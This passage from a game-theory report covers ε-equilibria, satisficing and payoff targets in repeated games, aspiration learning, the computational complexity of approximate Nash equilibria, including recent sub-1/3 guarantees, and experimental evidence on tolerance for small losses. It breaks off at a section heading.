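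Two players share a surplus worth 2δ⁻ᵗ in period t, where δ is the discount factor, so it grows just enough to offset discounting. In each period, both say "take" or "pass" at the same time, and the game ends when either player takes. A player who takes alone gets half the surplus, and the other gets nothing. If both take, the surplus shrinks by 1 and they split the rest.

In present value at the start, taking alone is worth 1 in every period, and a joint take in period t is worth 1 − δᵗ/2 to each player. Waiting helps both players because the loss from taking together, δᵗ/2, shrinks as t grows. But each would rather take one period before the other does. If both plan to take in period t, a player who instead takes alone in period t − 1 gains δᵗ/2 in present value, or δ/2 as valued in period t − 1.

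With δ = 0.9, the contemporaneous gain is 0.45 in every period. For any tolerance below 0.45, the only pure contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium is for both players to take immediately, which gives each 0.5. The ex ante gain shrinks as t grows, so with a tolerance of 0.01, both can pass until period 38, and each gets a present value of about 0.99.

The players in this example could wait under a contemporaneous standard that allowed a shortfall of one percent instead of a fixed amount. By period 37, a player who takes alone receives about 49.3, and one who waits for the joint take expects about 48.9. Taking alone gains her 0.45, less than one percent of what she expects from waiting. The same standard would still rule out cooperation in the last round of the dilemma, where cooperating gives up a third of the available payoff.

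### Averaging over the remaining rounds

Radner himself proposed a measure that, after each history, averages payoffs over the current round and all remaining rounds. The gain from defecting stays at 1, but the measure spreads it over fewer rounds as the end approaches.

Suppose that the players cooperate up to round m and defect afterwards, with the usual trigger if anybody defects early. The most tempting moment to defect is round m itself, when T − m + 1 rounds remain, including the current one. The condition is

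1/(T − m + 1) ≤ ε, or m ≤ T + 1 − 1/ε.

With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, cooperation can last 901 rounds. Defecting in round 901 gains a player an average of exactly 0.01 per round over the last 100 rounds. In round 902 the average gain would be 1/99, which exceeds ε, so both players defect for the last 99 rounds. Cooperation can last 9,901 rounds in a game of 10,000, but only one round in a game of 100.

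Unlike the average over the whole game, this measure predicts that cooperation stops before the end. Nash expected something similar in the hundred-round experiment, "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". However, 901 is only an upper limit, and the players may also stop after 400 rounds or never cooperate at all.

A small average loss per round can add up to a large total. With a million rounds and a tolerance of 0.01, a player may forgo 10,000 over the whole game. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, therefore also limit the total loss after every history to a fixed amount Ω, and call the result an "Ω-satisficing equilibrium". Despite the name, this limits a player's regret and does not involve a payoff target. They acknowledge that a fixed limit has its own weakness, since Ω may be large compared with what is left to earn towards the end of a long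 game.

They then show that requiring both limits at once excludes very little. For each game there is a single Ω that works for every ε. If the game is long enough and the players are patient enough, their average payoffs can be arbitrarily close to almost any payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets at least what the others could hold her to. Such results are called folk theorems, because game theorists knew the version for infinitely repeated games before anyone published it.

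The proof needs a tolerance only near the end of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a tolerance of 1 makes both mutual cooperation and mutual defection acceptable in the last round. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 more than mutual defection, so the players can make it conditional on cooperation in round T − 1. A player who defects in round T − 1 gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the last round, so cooperating is an exact best reply. The future reward for cooperating is even larger in every earlier round.

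In games where players can change their actions by small amounts, the tolerance can be as small as we like. In the joint project from the first section, the only one-shot equilibrium has both partners put in an effort of 10 and earn $100 each. If both put in 10.2 in the last round, each earns $102, and neither could gain more than one cent by changing. Suppose they do this only if nobody has deviated before, and otherwise return to 10. In the round before the last, both can then put in 12.8 and earn $128, because the best deviation gains $1.96 but loses the extra $2 in the last round. One round earlier, both can put in 20.9 and earn $209, because the best deviation gains $29.70 but loses $30 over the last two rounds.

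One cent of tolerance in the last round thus lets each partner earn an extra $109 two rounds earlier. The profile also passes the contemporaneous test with a tolerance of one cent. Benoît and Krishna credit Chou and Geanakoplos with the general theorem, which holds for any positive Ω in games with continuously variable actions and an inefficient equilibrium. The objection about the last round is therefore decisive for the dilemma, where the smallest possible lapse lowers a player's payoff by 1, but much weaker for firms choosing output, because they can make very small concessions.

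### Endless games as limits of long ones

An endless dilemma has no last round from which to start backward induction. With δ = 0.9, two players with trigger strategies each expect 2 + 2(0.9) + 2(0.81) + … = 20, while defecting immediately earns only 3, so cooperation forever is an exact subgame perfect equilibrium. But the only exact equilibrium of any finite version, however long, is constant defection. Some exact equilibria of the endless game are therefore not limits of exact equilibria of longer and longer finite games.

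ε-equilibrium removes this jump. If we cut the endless game off after T rounds, the trigger strategies have an ex ante regret of 0.9ᵀ⁻¹. That is just under 0.01 for 45 rounds and about 0.0001 for 89. Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*, a chapter that reprints their 1983 paper, prove that this holds in general. A profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium of the endless game exactly when it is the limit of ex ante perfect ε-equilibria of games cut off after T rounds, with ε going to 0 and T going to infinity.

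The theorem requires continuity at infinity, the condition from the section on zero tolerance under which the distant future hardly affects payoffs. The take-or-pass game violates it because its surplus grows as fast as discounting shrinks it. Passing until period 38, 100 or 1,000 gives an ex ante ε-equilibrium in each case, and the later the stopping period, the smaller the ε. But these strategies converge to passing forever, which earns nothing and is not an equilibrium.

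The theorem also implies that if the ε-equilibria of the long finite games shrink towards a single profile, the endless game has only one equilibrium. The finite dilemma has a single perfect equilibrium, and so does a finite bargaining game in which two people take turns proposing how to divide a shrinking pie. But a small tolerance adds many more profiles to the dilemma than to the bargaining game, which is why the endless dilemma has many equilibria when players are patient, while the endless bargaining game has just one. *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1986) extended the approach to other sequences of games, such as games whose possible actions lie on a finer and finer grid.

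Contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibria cannot replace the ex ante ones in this theorem. Mailath and colleagues observe that when ε is small, constant defection is the only contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium outcome of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, however long the game, so the equilibria never approach endless cooperation. The ex ante condition is therefore the right one for relating finite games to endless ones mathematically, even for someone who doubts that it describes how a player would behave on reaching the last round.

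### Rubinstein's doubts

Ariel Rubinstein's discussion of these puzzles in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) focuses on what the tolerance is supposed to explain. In his example, two players decide in each of T periods whether to stop or continue. Each player gets 3 for every period in which both continue. The game ends when either player stops. If only one stops, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if both stop, each gets 1. In the only Nash equilibrium outcome, both stop in the first period, although continuing to the end would give each 3T.

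If neither player ever stops, the best deviation is to stop in the last period, which gains 2. Continuing to the end is therefore an ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least 2, measured in total payoff. Like Dixon, Rubinstein interprets ε as a cost of changing course, and he includes in it the discomfort of breaking a convention. He does not find this explanation persuasive, because the same ε justifies continuing for any number of periods T, including T = 1, when the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

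The criticism applies fully to a fixed tolerance for the total gain. It does not apply to a tolerance for the average gain, which is 2 when T = 1 and 0.02 when T = 100. But the objection about the last round applies to an average over the whole game. Radner's average over the remaining rounds avoids both problems, because it treats the last round of any game as a one-shot dilemma. There is still no explanation for why a player should ignore a gain of 1 with 100 rounds left and take it with 99 left, when the money is the same.

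Rubinstein also considers the difficulty of counting, an explanation that does depend on the length of the game. To stop in period T, a player must keep track of the periods, and if each extra step of counting lowers the payoff by at least 2/(T − 1), the gain of 2 is not worth it. With 100 periods, a reduction of about 0.02 per step is enough. He rejects this too as a resolution, and doubts that people would stop immediately even if they had all the time and talent needed to analyse a fairly short game. He thinks the real problem is that people do not ordinarily reason by induction, though it is a standard method of proof. Elsewhere he has argued that players generally perceive a long finite game as an endless one. Benoît and Krishna find it curious that otherwise rational players should see twenty rounds as infinitely many, and note that the endless model gives no particular reason to expect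 cooperation to collapse near the end.

### A player with a target

A payoff target avoids backward induction more simply. Suppose both players want at least 2 in each round. Mutual cooperation gives them 2 in every round, including the last, so neither has a reason to defect, however long the game is. The same holds for any lower target. Backward induction cannot start, because its first step requires a player in round T to defect for 3 when she is satisfied with 2.

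These players also don't need a trigger or patience. Each round satisfies them on its own, so the argument applies to a one-round game as well as a thousand-round game. Rubinstein's objection to a constant ε therefore applies here too, though a satisficer need not see it as a problem. If a payoff of 2 is enough for her, she has no more reason to defect in a single round than at the end of a long series.

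Cooperation is as fragile in a repeated game with a known last round as in a single round, because a satisfied player also has no reason to cooperate. A trigger strategy therefore becomes useful again, even if only one player has a payoff target.

Suppose Row maximises her total payoff, while Column wants an average of at least 1.9 over the game and uses a trigger strategy. Row's best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Column receives 2 in each of the first T − 1 rounds and −1 in the last, for an average of 2 − 3/T, which meets his target if the game has at least 30 rounds. Row is then playing an exact best reply and Column is satisfied, although he could have earned 1 more by defecting in the last round himself, or 2 more by starting to defect one round earlier.

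## How players and algorithms reach a tolerable profile

A player needs only her own payoff to check whether she has met a target, so she can adjust her play towards it without knowing the payoff table, or even that she has an opponent. Checking whether her payoff is within a tolerance of the best she could get is harder. If she cannot calculate what her best reply would earn, she has to try each of her actions and hope that the other players do not change theirs in the meantime.

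### Aspiration learning

Simon's house seller lowers her price when nobody will pay it. Aspiration learning applies a similar rule to repeated games. A player repeats her action if its payoff reaches her aspiration level. If the payoff falls short, she may switch, and a larger shortfall makes switching more likely. Her aspiration also drifts towards the payoffs she receives. Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) studied two such players in games with two actions each, including the prisoner's dilemma. They added small random shocks, called trembles, that occasionally move a player's aspiration.

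Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011), in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, spell out a version of the rule. Let a be a player's aspiration and u her payoff in the current round. Her next aspiration is

a + w(u − a) + r,

where w is the speed of updating, between 0 and 1, and r is the tremble, which is zero in most rounds. If u is at least a, she repeats her action. Otherwise she switches with probability c(a − u), up to some maximum below 1, where c is a positive constant.

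In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with w = 0.1, c = 0.25 and no trembles, suppose that both players defect and have an aspiration of 1. Each gets 0, so each switches with probability 0.25, and both aspirations drop to 0.9. If both switch, which has probability 1/16, each gets 2 in the next round. They are then satisfied and keep cooperating as their aspirations rise towards 2. If only one switches, the new cooperator gets −1, which is 1.9 below her aspiration, so she switches back with probability 0.475. The defector gets 3, so he is satisfied and keeps defecting.

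As long as both aspirations are above 0 and no higher than 2, mutual cooperation is the only profile that satisfies both players. They keep moving until they find it or until their aspirations have dropped too far, so the outcome depends heavily on how fast aspirations update. In the example, the probability that neither player ever switches and both learn to accept 0 is about 0.5 percent when w is 0.1 and about 33 percent when w is 0.5.

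Chasparis and colleagues prove that, without trembles, players following their rule eventually stop changing their actions, and they may stop at any profile. Even a cooperator facing a defector will stop switching if she happens to cooperate long enough for her aspiration to fall to −1.

Trembles favour mutual cooperation because it is much harder to leave than the other profiles. Suppose both players defect and have come to expect 0. A tremble raises Row's aspiration to 0.4, so she is slightly dissatisfied and may try cooperating. She gets −1 and soon switches back, but Column has received 3 and now expects more than 0. If Row's aspiration is still above 0 as well, both are dissatisfied with mutual defection, and with some luck they switch to cooperation in the same round and stay there. A tremble can also interrupt mutual cooperation and set off a spell of defection. But both aspirations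 then start near 2, and if they fall slowly, the players will almost certainly return to mutual cooperation before they learn to accept 0. Ray and colleagues prove that both players end up cooperating most of the time if aspirations adjust slowly enough and trembles are rare enough.

These players cooperate without a trigger strategy and without knowing the payoffs, although each could always gain 1 by defecting. The rule also gives them some protection that fixed targets do not. Against an opponent who always defects, a player who follows the rule mostly defects too, because her aspiration settles near 0 and cooperating earns her −1.

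Other aspiration rules do not favour cooperation so clearly. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001), players can settle on any pair of actions that gives each of them more than they could guarantee alone, provided no other pair is better for one player without being worse for the other. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. Players can also settle on a strict Nash equilibrium in which neither would lose if the other deviated, such as mutual defection, so the outcome depends on their initial aspirations. In *Essays in Economic Theory* (Yi, 2014), players compare their target with a running estimate of what their action is worth, instead of with the latest payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, they end up always cooperating or always defecting, depending on their past play.

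Chasparis and colleagues extend the approach to more players and actions, but only in coordination games, where, roughly, some profiles are best for everybody. In one of their examples, two players each get 4 if both choose A and 3 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 2. Both matching profiles are exact Nash equilibria, so regret is zero at each. Players who learn by aspiration spend almost all their time at the better one if updating is slow and trembles are rare. This theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets more than either player gets from mutual cooperation. Chasparis and colleagues also say they correct an earlier two-player model with trembling aspirations, apparently the one by Ray and colleagues, so the result for the prisoner's dilemma is worth rechecking.

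### Switching to one of the k best replies

Aiming for a top-k equilibrium takes more information, because players have to see what the others are doing. Pradelski and Tarbush describe an adjustment process for players with this information. In each period, every player has some chance of reconsidering her action. When she reconsiders, she keeps her action if nothing has changed since the last time she did so. Otherwise, she picks at random one of her k best replies to the others' current actions.

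In the 11–20 game, players who accept only best replies never settle. Each undercuts the other by one shekel until one asks for 11, the other goes back to 20, and the undercutting starts again. Players who accept their two best replies can settle, because asking for 20 is always one of the two. Suppose both ask for 15 and Row reconsiders first. Her two best replies are 14 and 20. If she picks 20, Column's two best replies are 19 and 20, and he may also pick 20. Either player might still move to 19 on reconsidering, but if both keep 20, nothing has changed since either last decided, and they ask for 20 from then on. Players who reconsider at different times are certain to settle eventually on one of the game's three top-2 equilibria.

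Pradelski and Tarbush prove that the process reaches a top-k equilibrium with probability 1 in nearly all games with many players, if every player accepts at least two replies and the number of actions per player stays below some fixed limit. As in their existence theorem, "nearly all" means that the share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. The theorem does not bound how long the process takes or identify which equilibrium the players will reach, and a game can have a great many equilibria.

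### Satisficing paths

If players may use mixed strategies, there is always a short path to an exact Nash equilibrium along which no player abandons a best reply. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) defines a satisficing path as a sequence of profiles in which any player who is using a best reply keeps her strategy in the next period. The other players may switch to any strategy, including a worse one. Although "satisficing" usually means accepting less than the best, a player on such a path is satisfied only when her regret is zero.

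Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that in every finite game, from every starting profile, some satisficing path reaches a Nash equilibrium in at most as many steps as there are players. In matching pennies, for example, suppose Row wins when the coins match and both players show heads. Row is satisfied and must keep showing heads. If Column switches to tails, Row starts losing and switches too, and this can repeat forever. If Column instead switches to showing heads with probability 0.4, Row would do better with tails and Column would do better by always showing tails, so both are dissatisfied. Both may then switch to showing each side with probability 1/2, which is the equilibrium.

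The proof works by making players dissatisfied. At each step, the dissatisfied players change strategies so that they all remain dissatisfied and at least one satisfied player is no longer playing a best reply. If everyone becomes dissatisfied, they can all jump to a Nash equilibrium together. Otherwise, they reach a point where no such move exists. With the satisfied players' strategies held fixed, the dissatisfied players then face a smaller game, which has a Nash equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and they jump to it. The difficult part is showing that the satisfied players remain satisfied after the jump. They do because their regret is zero at profiles arbitrarily close to the new one, and regret changes continuously.

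In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Row defects and Column cooperates. Defecting is Row's best choice whatever Column does, so Column switches to defecting too.

The theorem shows that a path exists but gives players no way to find it. Choosing each move requires seeing the whole payoff table, and the final jump requires already knowing an equilibrium. Players who experiment at random when dissatisfied might still happen upon such a path. In regret testing, an earlier procedure of this kind, a player keeps her strategy if it earns within ε of the best available payoff and otherwise draws a new one at random.

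Yongacoglu and colleagues do not know whether their theorem still holds if players within a small ε of a best reply must also keep their current strategies. This tolerance increases the number of profiles where a path can end, but it also leaves fewer paths because more players must keep their strategies.

### Why exact equilibria are hard to compute

The equilibrium needed for that final jump always exists, but finding it can be very hard even with the whole payoff table. The search is like following arrows through a huge set of points, starting from one with an arrow out and none in. Each point has at most one arrow in and one out. You can never return to a point you have visited, because that would require a second arrow into it or an arrow into the start. There are finitely many points, so the path must end. But a short rule can describe a network with 2¹⁰⁰ points, and the path may pass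 through most of them.

PPAD is the class of problems that we can translate into finding the end of such a line. Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to this class, and Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, together with Chen, Deng and Teng, showed that it is as hard as any other problem in the class, even with only two players. A fast method for finding Nash equilibria would also quickly find the end of any such line, so researchers doubt that such a method exists.

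A tolerance does not help if it shrinks too quickly as the game grows. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, a paper from September 2026, restates the known result that finding an ε-equilibrium remains as hard as any problem in PPAD when ε is one divided by a power of the game's size. It focuses mainly on tolerances that stay constant or shrink more slowly, for which a better method exists.

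### Searching through short lists

In 2003, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found a method for building an ε-equilibrium from any Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1. The method draws a list of actions at random from each player's mixed strategy, and each player then plays a random entry from her own list. If the lists are long enough, each player behaves almost as she would in the Nash equilibrium, so every action of her opponent earns nearly what it did before, and the new profile is an ε-equilibrium.

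With n actions per player, lists whose length is proportional to log n / ε² are enough for an ε-equilibrium. Each list has to be accurate for all n of the opponent's actions, but the chance of a large error for any one of them falls exponentially with the list's length, so the length needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. In matching pennies, suppose each player picks at random from a list of three heads and two tails. The player who wants a match wins with probability 0.52 and could win with probability 0.6, a regret of 0.08. The other player wins with probability 0.48 and could also win with probability 0.6, a regret of 0.12. The lists therefore give a 0.12-equilibrium.

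An algorithm can use this fact without knowing the equilibrium, by trying every pair of lists of the right length, calculating both players' regrets, and stopping at the first pair for which both are at most ε. Each check is quick, because it only compares each player's payoff with those of her n pure actions. But the number of pairs grows roughly like n raised to the power log n / ε². Squaring the number of actions squares the running time of a method that takes n² or n³ steps, but it raises the running time of this search to the fourth power. Computer scientists call such growth quasi-polynomial. It is much slower than exponential growth but still too fast for the search to be practical in large games.

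For small tolerances, the search through lists may be close to the fastest method possible. In 2016, the computer scientist Aviad Rubinstein (not Ariel Rubinstein, who co-designed the 11–20 game) proved that for some fixed ε above zero, any method needs nearly as much time, assuming that finding the end of a line in PPAD takes exponential time. Most researchers in the field find that assumption plausible, but nobody has proved it. Under the same assumption and another unproved conjecture about PPAD, the September 2026 paper shows that no method can have an exponent that grows much more slowly than log n / ε² as ε shrinks. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples log n / ε².

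### Below one third

Fast methods exist for larger tolerances. A 2006 method by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees ε = 1/2. It picks any action for Row, finds Column's best reply to it, and then finds Row's best reply to that. Column plays her best reply for certain, and Row plays each of her two actions with probability 1/2. Row plays a best reply half the time and loses at most 1 the other half, so her regret is at most 1/2. Column's action is a best reply to one of Row's two actions, so her regret is also at most 1/2.

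In the 11–20 game, payoffs run from 11 to 39 shekels, so a tolerance of 1/2 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 14 shekels. If Row's initial action is 20, Column asks for 19 and Row mixes 20 and 18. Row's regret is then 9 shekels and Column's is zero. If Row's initial action is 11, Column asks for 20 and Row mixes 11 and 19. Row averages 25 when she could get 39, so her regret is 14, the most the method allows.

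Researchers lowered the guaranteed tolerance for two-player games to 0.382, then 0.364, then 0.3393 within a few years. The next improvement came in 2022, when Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3. The guarantees of 0.3393 and 1/3, and the later ones below, each include an arbitrarily small extra amount, and the algorithms take longer to run as that amount shrinks. In October 2026, two papers gave guarantees clearly below 1/3.

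An algorithm by Li and Li guarantees an epsilon of about 0.3095 in every two-player game. It builds on a method that Tsaknakis and Spirakis published in 2008, which starts from some profile and repeatedly makes small changes to both strategies to reduce the larger of the two regrets. If only one player's strategy changes, the problem is easy, because a profile that no small change improves is also the best one available. When both change at once, the search can get stuck at a profile with a large regret. The algorithm then combines the strategies at that profile with certain best replies to them to build a better one. Researchers had found games where the older algorithms do no better than their guarantees, so a better proof could not have improved those guarantees. Li and Li changed the construction, adding steps that choose how to mix the strategies already found.

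OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the new algorithm from a library of such steps and developed the proof. The proof treats the payoffs and regrets of the algorithm's strategies as unknowns and bounds the final regret by the largest value consistent with the inequalities they must satisfy. Because the algorithm uses only a handful of strategies, the size of this calculation doesn't depend on how many actions the players have, and the bound holds for games of any size. The project began after Davit Gondauri wrote to the researchers about a preprint that reported getting below 1/3 by 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

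The other October paper, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026), reaches about 0.2929, but only for symmetric games, in which both players face the same payoff table, as in the prisoner's dilemma and the 11–20 game. Jaillet and Farina look for a single mixed strategy that both players can use, and a short argument shows that 1/3 is always possible. A(p, q) is the payoff from using p against q. The argument uses an auxiliary zero-sum game in which one player picks two actions i and j, the other picks an action k, and the first wins A(i, k) − A(k, j) from the second. Linear programming solves zero-sum games quickly. The value v is the amount the first player wins on average when both play optimally.

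The second player's optimal strategy x limits the first player's winnings to v. No reply to x therefore earns more than v above what x earns against any action, including x itself, so if both players use x in the original game, their regret is at most v. The first player's optimal strategy mixes over pairs. Let a be the resulting mixture over i, and b the mixture over j. Since this strategy wins at least v whatever k is,

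A(a, k) ≥ A(k, b) + v for every k.

Averaging over k according to b gives A(a, b) ≥ A(b, b) + v ≥ v, and averaging according to a gives A(a, a) ≥ A(a, b) + v ≥ 2v. No payoff exceeds 1, so if both players use a, each player's regret is at most 1 − 2v. Either v or 1 − 2v is always at most 1/3.

Jaillet and Farina lower the guarantee by adjusting the strategy a, mixing in another strategy against which the most profitable deviations earn less. One adjustment brings the guarantee to about 0.323, thirteen bring it to 0.3, and with more adjustments it approaches 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.2929.

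*Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (November 2026), a paper on games with more than two players, cites a guarantee for general two-player games that has since been refined slightly to 0.30919.

These guarantees are for the worst possible game, and they are weak as predictions of play. On the scale from 0 to 1, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma has a regret of 0.25, so it counts as an epsilon-equilibrium at a tolerance of 0.3095. In the 11–20 game, that tolerance is about 8.7 shekels, so even the odd profile where one player asks for 12 and the other for 11 counts. The smallest tolerance that a fast method can guarantee is unknown, but it lies between Rubinstein's unspecified constant and 0.3095.

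Guarantees are weaker for the well-supported form, where every action in use must be nearly a best reply. Fast methods reached an epsilon of 2/3 in 2010 and 0.6528 in 2019, and Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis later lowered it to about 1/2.

More players also make the problem harder. Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha showed in 2008 how to turn a fast method with tolerance α into one for games with one more player and a tolerance of 1/(2 − α). Li and Li report that an earlier computer-aided design guarantees a tolerance of about 1/2 for three players. Applying the 2008 conversion repeatedly then gives 2/3 for four players, 3/4 for five and 4/5 for six. Every profile meets a tolerance of 1, so these guarantees become less meaningful as players are added. Some loss seems unavoidable, because *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) extends Rubinstein's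 lower bound to every fixed tolerance below 1, in games where the number of players is also fixed.

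## What experiments show

A payoff target is easiest to test on one person choosing alone, because no opponent can change the payoffs. Testing ε-equilibrium and ranked replies requires games, because researchers must compare each choice with what the other players did.

### Stopping levels in individual choice

A final choice does not show whether someone stopped searching after finding an option that was good enough, so Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, recorded what people selected while they were still searching. Students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts. The experimenters wrote each amount in words as a calculation with three or seven additions and subtractions, so working out its value took some effort.

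In the first experiment, 22 students could take as long as they liked. They missed the best option 38 percent of the time and earned an average of $3.12 less per choice than the best option would have paid. With 40 long calculations to look through, they missed it 65 percent of the time and earned $7.12 less. In the second experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time within two minutes, and the computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment. This gave them a reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected, so their changes of selection show how their search progressed.

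When the students switched options, they nearly always moved to a higher amount. Only 10 percent of rounds contained a switch that broke this pattern. This counts against the idea that the students examined every option but miscalculated. Most students also kept searching until the best amount they had found exceeded some level. Caplin and colleagues estimated the following levels.

| Options in the list | Short calculations | Long calculations |
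|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These levels correctly describe about 86 percent of the decisions to stop or continue when calculations were short and 78 percent when they were long, compared with 50 percent for random stopping. These figures may slightly overstate the fit, because the levels were estimated from the same decisions. Assuming that students searched for a fixed time fit the data less well, because students who found a high amount early stopped early.

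The stopping levels fall when the calculations are harder, as a theory of search costs would predict, but they also rise with the length of the list, which that theory does not predict. In the model of optimal search that Caplin and colleagues use, as in Radner's, the best stopping level does not depend on how many options are left. Amounts in the experiment averaged about $4, and large ones were rare. Given this distribution, a student who cared only about average earnings would stop at $10.05, the first experiment's level for 10 options with short calculations, if examining an option cost 32 cents. The same student would stop at $16.38, the level for 40 such options, only if the cost were 7 cents, yet the calculations were equally hard.

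The students may instead have judged what a good amount would be in a list of that length. The best of 10 such amounts averages about $11.70 and the best of 40 about $17, so the students' levels for short calculations were a dollar or two below these averages. A target chosen this way works partly like a tolerance. Other evidence on when people stop searching is also mixed. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure, and found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

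### Small losses in ultimatum bargaining

An experimenter can calculate each player's regret by comparing what she earned with what she would have earned from the best reply to the other subjects' actual play. Fudenberg and Levine (1997), in *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, did this for several experiments with stakes between $2 and $30 and found average losses of $0.03 to $0.64 per player. They allowed for the possibility that a player may not have had the information to see that another action was better. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives a higher figure of $0.99 for the $10 ultimatum game, perhaps because it counts losses due to missing information as mistakes.

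Measured by the money players lose, the theory fails less badly in the ultimatum game than the offers alone suggest. Backward induction predicts an offer of five cents, but many people offer half, or $5.00. Levine points out that proposers who misjudge which offers will be refused account for most of the losses. A proposer who always offers half never finds out whether she could have kept more.

The same $0.99 permits nearly opposite behaviour because a responder loses little by refusing a small offer, while the chance of a refusal matters a great deal to the proposer. If responders accept everything, the proposer's best reply is to offer five cents. But responders could instead refuse every offer under 99 cents, and refuse any other offer of x dollars below $5 with probability 0.99/x. A refusal gives up x dollars, so this costs a responder at most 99 cents on average, whatever the offer.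 A proposer then earns $4.04 on average by offering $2, $4.69 by offering $3, and no more than about $4.70 from any offer below $5. Offering $5 earns $5 and is an exact best reply, so the responders' tolerance is enough to move the best offer from five cents to $5.

Errors can also offset each other. In a voting experiment that Levine ran with Thomas Palfrey, individual choices were again very noisy. But when some people voted too often, others had less reason to vote, so total turnout stayed close to the equilibrium.

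### Changing only the cost of a mistake

The traveler's dilemma used in this report, with claims from 180 to 300, comes from an experiment in Goeree and Holt's 2001 paper, *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*. The paper reports on pairs of games that have the same Nash equilibria but different payoffs. Fifty students played each version of the dilemma once, for money, with claims in cents. The penalty for the higher claim was 180 cents in one version and 5 in the other. The only Nash equilibrium in both is (180, 180).

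With the large penalty, close to 80 percent of the students claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. With the small penalty, about as many claimed the maximum of 300, and the average was 280.

A flat tolerance predicts a change in this direction. With the small penalty, every matching pair is an ε-equilibrium once the tolerance reaches 4 cents. With the large penalty, undercutting gains 179 cents, so (180, 180) is the only ε-equilibrium at any tolerance up to 178 cents. Satisfaction equilibrium with fixed targets predicts no such change, because two travelers who both claim 300 receive 300 whatever the penalty.

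Simon's cautious rule, under which an option must reach the target whatever the other player does, explains the result better. Suppose a student wants at least 100 cents. With the small penalty, every claim meets this target because it guarantees at least 175. With the large penalty, only a claim of 180 does, because any higher claim pays nothing if the other student claims 180. Payoff targets can account for these choices if the students were unsure what the other would do, as they must have been in a game played once.

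A similar experiment with repeated play and claims from 80 to 200 used six penalties. As the penalty rose through 5, 10, 20, 25, 50 and 80 cents, the average claim in the last rounds was 195, 186, 119, 138, 85 and 81. If all players had the same tolerance, every matching claim would be an equilibrium up to some penalty, and only the lowest claim would be one above it. The more gradual decline suggests that people differ in what they tolerate, or that they make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose them more money.

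Goeree and Holt also varied the cost of carrying out a threat. In one game, the first player could make a move that lowered the second player's payoff, and the second player could then pay to punish the first. When punishing cost 40 cents, 88 percent of first players made the move. When it cost 2 cents, the pairs divided evenly among three outcomes: the first player held back, made the move and was punished, or made it and went unpunished. First players seem to have expected second players to ignore a loss of 2 cents but not one of 40 cents. Second players may also have wanted to get even, which a tolerance for small losses does not capture.

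### Lopsided matching pennies

Goeree and Holt's matching-pennies games are a stronger challenge to Nash equilibrium. The row player chose Top or Bottom, the column player chose Left or Right, and the row player won at (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right). In the symmetric version, the winner got 80 cents and the loser 40. The other two versions changed only the row player's prize at (Top, Left), to 320 cents or 44 cents.

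| Row's prize at (Top, Left) | Top: equilibrium | Top: observed | Left: equilibrium | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

In equilibrium, the row player's probabilities must make the column player indifferent between Left and Right. Since the column player's payoffs never change, the row player should choose Top half the time in every version of the game. The students in that role instead favored the row where their own payoffs were higher. The effect was weaker when people played such games repeatedly, but in one experiment it persisted after 50 rounds.

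Although this play is far from equilibrium, it cost the players little. With the 320-cent prize, Top earned an average of 84.8 cents against the actual column players and Bottom earned 73.6. Only 4 percent of row players chose Bottom, so row players lost under half a cent on average. Column players lost about 6 cents on average, because 16 percent of them chose Left, which earned 37 cents less than Right. In the 44-cent game, row players again lost under half a cent and column players about 7 cents. A plain ε-equilibrium with a tolerance of 7 cents therefore covers both results, but a well-supported one would need a tolerance of 34 to 37 cents.

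Levine and Zheng (2010), in *The Relationship of Economic Theory to Experiments*, plotted all approximate equilibria in which players lose no more than the subjects actually lost. Allowing each player a loss of up to 7 cents gives similar regions. In the 320-cent game, the probability of Left must be between about 7 and 26 percent, but that of Top can be anywhere from about 40 to 100 percent. In the 44-cent game, Left can range from about 45 to 100 percent and Top from 0 to 63 percent. The second region is much larger because the row player can lose at most 40 cents by choosing wrongly, compared with 280 in the first game. Each region contains the observed play, but it also contains the Nash equilibrium and doesn't explain why nearly every row player chose the same side.

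### Quantal response equilibrium

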